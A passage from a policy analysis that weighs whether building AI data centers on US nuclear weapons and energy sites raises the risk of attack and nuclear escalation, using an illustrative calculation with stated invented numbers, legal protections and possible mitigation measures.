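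All the numbers in this example are invented. The risk is the chance of a non-nuclear attack on the site within ten years, multiplied by the chance that such an attack leads to nuclear use.

| Invented case | Chance of attack in ten years | Chance that the attack leads to nuclear use | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons site alone | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Data center at an ordinary site | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
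| Data center at the weapons site | 1% | 15% | 0.15% |

The last row assumes that caution near nuclear weapons halves the number of attacks. It also assumes that any attack is three times as likely to end in nuclear use, because officials might mistake it for an attack on the arsenal.

The weapons site exists in any case, so its own 0.02 percent belongs in every total. (Adding the risks is accurate enough when they are this small. It assumes that the computers don't change the chance of an attack on the weapons work itself.)

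| Situation | Total if caution halves attacks, to 1% | Total if caution cuts attacks to 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons site, and no data center anywhere | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Weapons site, and a data center elsewhere | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Data center at the weapons site | 0.17% | 0.08% |

If caution halves attacks, adding the data center raises the risk at the weapons site from 0.02 to 0.17 percent, more than eightfold. Putting it there instead of somewhere else raises the total risk from 0.12 to 0.17 percent, or by about 40 percent.

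If caution cuts attacks to 0.4 percent, the data center still makes the weapons site four times as risky as it was, but putting it there becomes safer than putting it elsewhere.

The location makes no difference to the total risk if the chance of attack at the weapons site is about 0.67 percent. At that point, the chance of attack multiplied by 15 percent equals the 0.10 percent risk at an ordinary site. The weapons site's own 0.02 percent is in both totals, so it cancels out. Caution would therefore have to prevent two-thirds of the attacks to make up for the misreading.

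Building at the weapons site raises the risk if the share of attacks that caution doesn't prevent, multiplied by the factor by which misreading raises the chance that an attack escalates, is above one. If misreading doubles that chance, caution has to prevent half of the attacks to keep the risk from rising. If misreading makes escalation ten times as likely, caution has to prevent 90 percent.

The rule doesn't require the original 2 percent or 5 percent, which is useful because there have been far too few recent attacks on nuclear sites to estimate such figures. The two ratios are also unknown, but a war game or survey could give at least some idea of them.

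### Where the simple rule goes wrong

In the example, an attacker who is afraid to hit the weapons site gives up, but a real one might attack another American data center instead. If half of the deterred attackers did that, the break-even chance of attack at the weapons site would fall from 0.67 to 0.4 percent, so caution would have to deter 80 percent of attackers. If all of them did, building at the weapons site could never lower the total risk, because the same number of attacks would happen and some would be at the more dangerous site.

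Federal land could also affect whether a company builds at all, since the Energy Department advertises its sites partly on speed. If a developer turned away from Savannah River had only an even chance of building the same data center elsewhere, the total without the Savannah River project would be 0.07 percent, and the project would add 0.10 percentage points instead of 0.05. For a company as determined to build as OpenAI, comparing the project with the same data center built elsewhere is probably more accurate. Which comparison fits Savannah River is harder to judge because no tenant is known.

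Averages can also mislead when they combine very different attacks. The example lumps together a hacker stealing files and a submarine firing cruise missiles, though the missile strike is much more likely to lead to nuclear war. If caution mainly discouraged hackers, half of the attacks could disappear while most of the danger remained. Anyone making a real estimate should calculate the risk from each type of attack separately and then add the results.

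### What changes the numbers at a real site

Current warhead work at a site affects both ratios. An attacker has more reason to avoid the site, and officials in Washington have more reason to fear that any attack on it was aimed at the arsenal. When the work ends, the attacker's caution may fade sooner than the risk that Washington misreads an attack, because a rival has months to learn that a plant has closed, while an American officer has only minutes to identify a target.

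A few miles between a data center and nuclear material are enough to keep a stray conventional warhead from hitting a tritium building, and they give officials a little more time to see where a missile is going. At 550 miles an hour, a cruise missile covers ten miles in about 65 seconds. Savannah River is big enough for a ten-mile gap, but Paducah and Portsmouth are each only about two and a half miles across, a distance the missile would cover in 16 seconds.

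Sharing power and water can cancel out the benefit of putting a data center far from the weapons buildings. An attacker can shut down a large cluster without hitting the computers, by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. If the same substation supplied the cluster and the tritium buildings, one drone could cut the power to both, and officials would see a data center and a warhead plant fail at the same moment.

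A data center at Savannah River could share some infrastructure with the site. A summary of the bidding documents for NNSA's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land* describes the site's own power grid and a river-water system that can draw about 250,000 gallons a minute, with rules for dividing the water among tenants. The data center could buy grid power until its own generation was ready. The documents also cover cybersecurity reviews of network connections, so the agency is at least aware that a link between the tenant's network and the government's would need checking.

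The same documents describe the computing as mainly commercial, and people working in the tenant's own buildings would not need security clearances. That should make an attack there look less like an attack on the arsenal. But Section 4 of Executive Order 14299 (Federal Register, 2025) requires the energy secretary to start designating AI data centers at Energy Department sites as "critical defense facilities", where appropriate. It also treats the electrical equipment they need as defense critical.

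The label comes from a law about protecting the power grid, and it doesn't mean that a data center is helping to fight a war. The order lets the secretary decide which data centers get the label. Still, a Chinese or Russian planner looking for signs of military use would find few plainer signs, and an official in Washington who knew of the label might take an attack more seriously.

### Radioactive releases and on-site reactors

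A strike on a data center could also become more dangerous if it released radioactive or toxic material. Darya Dolzikova, a nuclear policy specialist, examines this danger in *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack*, an April 2025 RUSI paper based on past attacks and interviews with more than 30 experts.

The danger depends largely on what the facility does. Dolzikova explains that uranium that has never been in a reactor is only weakly radioactive, so enrichment plants are mainly a chemical hazard. They handle uranium hexafluoride, a compound that reacts with moisture in the air to form poisonous fluorine compounds. The worst effects are usually near the release. Reactors and stores of used fuel are much more dangerous, because used fuel contains intensely radioactive substances that fresh uranium doesn't.

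Paducah and Portsmouth present mostly a chemical danger because both still hold large stocks of depleted uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders. Idaho holds spent navy fuel. Savannah River's L Area stores spent fuel from American and foreign research reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*.

A power reactor built for the data center would bring the two kinds of target together. Attackers who want to cut off a nuclear power station's electricity tend to target its power lines and water supply rather than the reactor, because they assume this is safer. Dolzikova calls that assumption only partly true. A reactor needs outside power and water to stay safe, and its diesel generators can't replace outside power indefinitely. An attacker who wanted only to shut down the data center could hit the switchyard between it and the reactor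 and unintentionally cause a nuclear accident.

Dolzikova's main concern is that contamination from a release might drift into a third country and draw it into the war. In June 2023, for example, senators from both parties proposed in a resolution that an attack on a nuclear facility should trigger NATO's mutual defense clause if it spread radioactive material onto the alliance's territory. The Senate never adopted the resolution.

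This matters less for the American sites than for Ukraine's. The United States is in NATO, so a missile strike on South Carolina could trigger the alliance's collective defense clause without any release of radiation. A release would matter more for its effect on the American public and on the president's response. Dolzikova suggests that governments may see an attack on a nuclear facility as a "half-step" between conventional war and the use of nuclear weapons. If so, a release would make escalation more likely even if everyone knew the attacker was aiming at the computers.

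Fear would probably spread much farther than the radioactive material. In 1987, an accident with a radioactive source in the Brazilian city of Goiânia contaminated about 260 people and killed four, but more than 112,000 sought help. A president facing panic on that scale after a foreign attack would be under great pressure to retaliate forcefully. If American forces bombed a nuclear site in Russia or China in response, the fallout could cross into other countries.

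These arguments are about what could happen. Dolzikova interviewed no Russian or Chinese experts and leaves out sabotage and cyberattacks, the most likely ways for a rival to attack the computers in peacetime. Sokolski (2025), in *When Nuclear Plants Become Military Targets*, also describes a more hopeful group of analysts, who point out that repeated attacks on reactors have never caused a radioactive release and that newer designs have fuel that resists melting.

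The danger from new reactors is also years away. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) report in *Fission for Algorithms* that nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years, and that only five small modular reactors, the factory-built type that AI companies favor, were operating worldwide. They criticize the rush to build reactors for AI, which they fear will weaken safety reviews. If they are right about the timetable, a reactor would add little to the risk at Savannah River over the next ten years and more after that.

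### What the law of war protects

The law protects nuclear power stations better than warhead plants. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that also sets the usual test for military targets, bans attacks on nuclear power stations if the attacks could release radioactivity and cause severe civilian losses. The ban applies even if the station is a military objective, and it covers other military objectives nearby if hitting them could cause such a release, according to the treaty text in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Practice Relating to Rule 42*.

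Völkerrechtsblog, a German international law blog, points out that other nuclear facilities fall outside this core rule. So only the general rules on military targets and civilian harm apply to tritium buildings, pit factories, enrichment plants and separate stores of used fuel.

If the treaty applied, a reactor at Savannah River could give legal protection to a data center next to it, which the tritium plant does not do. But the reactor can lose its own protection if its power gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. If the armed forces came to depend on AI running there, both the reactor and the computers could become lawful targets.

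Sharing a network might also weaken a nuclear site's legal protection from attack. Lasley (2025) argues that a state which develops cyberweapons on the same computer infrastructure as its nuclear facilities loses the protection of the ban on attacking those facilities, and owes its own civilians extra safeguards. This is one lawyer's argument about cyberweapons, but the same reasoning could extend to military AI on a network that also served a reactor.

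Russia and China have joined the protocol, but the United States hasn't. The protocol binds its members toward a non-member only if that country accepts and applies it in the conflict, so Russian and Chinese membership alone would not protect American sites. *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) describes a weaker rule, which the ICRC considers binding on every country, requiring "particular care" in attacks on nuclear power stations and on installations near them. Apart from the Geneva Conventions' additional protocols, the only multilateral treaty that deals with attacks on nuclear facilities is the one that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, according to *Attacks on nuclear facilities* (2022) from VCDNP, a research center in Vienna. Neither that treaty nor the separate agreement between India and Pakistan covers Savannah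 River.

### The two comparisons at each site

Nobody can put reliable percentages on the five sites, but it is possible to judge which way each comparison points.

| Site | Compared with no data center | Compared with the same data center elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | Higher risk | Could be higher or lower; the location matters most here |
| Portsmouth | Higher risk, probably the largest increase | Little difference, perhaps slightly higher |
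| Paducah | Higher risk | Little difference |
| Idaho | Depends on what anyone builds | Little difference far from reactors and used fuel, higher close to them |
| Oak Ridge | No increase without a project | Would depend mainly on the distance from Y-12 |

Savannah River is the only site where both caution and misreading are likely to be strong, so the break-even rule is most relevant there. Attackers can easily find other data centers to hit, which weakens the case for building there. On balance, the risk seems modestly higher than at an ordinary site, but a shared substation or an adjacent reactor could make the increase considerably larger.

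Most of the added risk at Portsmouth comes from OpenAI's plan to train its most advanced models there. That plan would give a fearful rival the same reason to attack if the campus were in Texas. The old uranium plant next door adds a chemical hazard and a name that could confuse someone in the first few minutes of a crisis. Moving the buildings off federal land would barely reduce the risk, because most of them are already planned for private land beside it.

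Paducah is similar but smaller, and its tenants are unknown. It is also less of a nuclear project than the Department of Energy first intended. *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors* (Akers, December 2025) described three phases of development that would include advanced nuclear power. *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes a project with gas turbines and batteries on or near 785 acres of leased land, which would send spare electricity to the regional grid. An attack on those turbines could therefore affect homes in Kentucky too, but it would not damage a reactor.

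In Idaho, a radioactive release is a bigger concern than an attack being mistaken for one on the nuclear arsenal, because the site has reactors and used fuel but no warhead work. The Department of Energy gives priority there to data centers that come with their own energy projects, which could include advanced reactors. The land on offer includes a tract that engineers had already studied for a canceled NuScale reactor project, Exchange Monitor reports. Amazon Web Services wants to connect a portable data center to MARVEL, a test reactor that will produce at most 20 kilowatts of electricity, according to Idaho National Laboratory. That could power about 15 advanced AI chips, too few to make the data center a worthwhile target.

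Oak Ridge has no data center project to assess. If the department revives the idea, the two parcels it offered would be much better choices than land beside Y-12. Pounds reports that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, is pursuing a small reactor at nearby Clinch River and has cited data centers in its demand forecasts. A future project could therefore depend on a reactor outside its site.

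### Steps that would lower the risk, and what they cost

Physical separation costs least if it is planned before construction starts. At Savannah River, the NNSA has offered ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres and expects to lease about 450 of them, so it has room to choose land far from the tritium buildings, the pit factory and the used fuel. Building farther away would require longer roads, pipes and power lines, and might cause some delay. It would also sacrifice closeness to existing nuclear facilities, which the Energy Department's evaluation counted in the site's favor.

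Separate substations, water pumps and networks would keep an attack on the computers from spreading to the weapons work. The Savannah River plan already includes about twice as much generation as the data center needs, so the main drawback may be delay, since a tenant that couldn't use shared lines at first might have to wait for its own power plant. If the project later adds a reactor, engineers could give its safety systems a power supply that doesn't run through the data center's switchyard. That would cost more but remove the easiest route to an accidental release.

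Keeping military work out of the commercial buildings would weaken both the reason and the legal case for attacking them. *Dual-Purpose Objects*, from the Lieber Institute, a law of war center at West Point, argues that lawyers have to judge a data center by its component parts. A separate building for classified work would make that easier. But the armed forces could no longer borrow spare computing in a crisis, and they might have to pay for machines that sit idle much of the time.

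Public statements about a site's use are easy to make, but rivals have little reason to believe them. Satellites can't show what the chips are doing, and American officials keep linking the projects to national defense. When the NNSA invited proposals for Savannah River, its administrator, Brandon Williams, predicted that the agency's AI work would affect national security "as the Manhattan Project did in the 1940s". Rivals would have more reason to believe a statement that a site was purely commercial if officials stopped making that comparison and the energy secretary chose not to designate the data center a critical defense facility. The data center would then go without whatever extra protection for its power supply the designation brings.

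A convincing statement could also add risk, because a rival that believed the data center had nothing to do with nuclear weapons might be less afraid to attack. Anything that makes the computers look more ordinary from outside could have the same effect. In terms of the worked example, these measures reduce both misreading and caution, so they could raise or lower the overall risk.

Briefing American officials avoids this problem because it changes how they would interpret an attack without changing what the attacker fears. Warning centers could have maps showing where the computers are, which plants have closed, and how long the arsenal could last without the remaining plants. Officials could use these maps in exercises. This would require staff time and some sharing of sensitive information, but it would probably bring the most benefit for the effort of all these measures.

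Stronger defenses are a more expensive option. Former officials and industry insiders have suggested bringing data center security closer to the standard of nuclear plants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*. Savannah River already has armed guards, but they can't stop a cruise missile. Air defenses might, but the military has few to spare. Dolzikova also warns that placing military equipment near a nuclear facility can increase the danger to it.

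Spreading the computing over more places would make each one less worth attacking. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends this for data centers in general. Companies would have to pay for more land, power connections and fiber, and training a model across distant sites is harder. At Portsmouth, the risk depends much more on the campus's size than on its location, so splitting up the computing would reduce it more than moving the whole campus elsewhere.

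The United States could also propose an agreement with Russia or China not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, like the one between India and Pakistan. The agreement would have to mention data centers to protect them, and the governments would have to exchange lists of sites. The bigger obstacle is that the United States would have to give up the option of attacking nuclear facilities, which it has used. Dolzikova thinks stronger legal bans have failed largely because governments want to remain free to bomb nuclear facilities that might help an enemy build a weapon.
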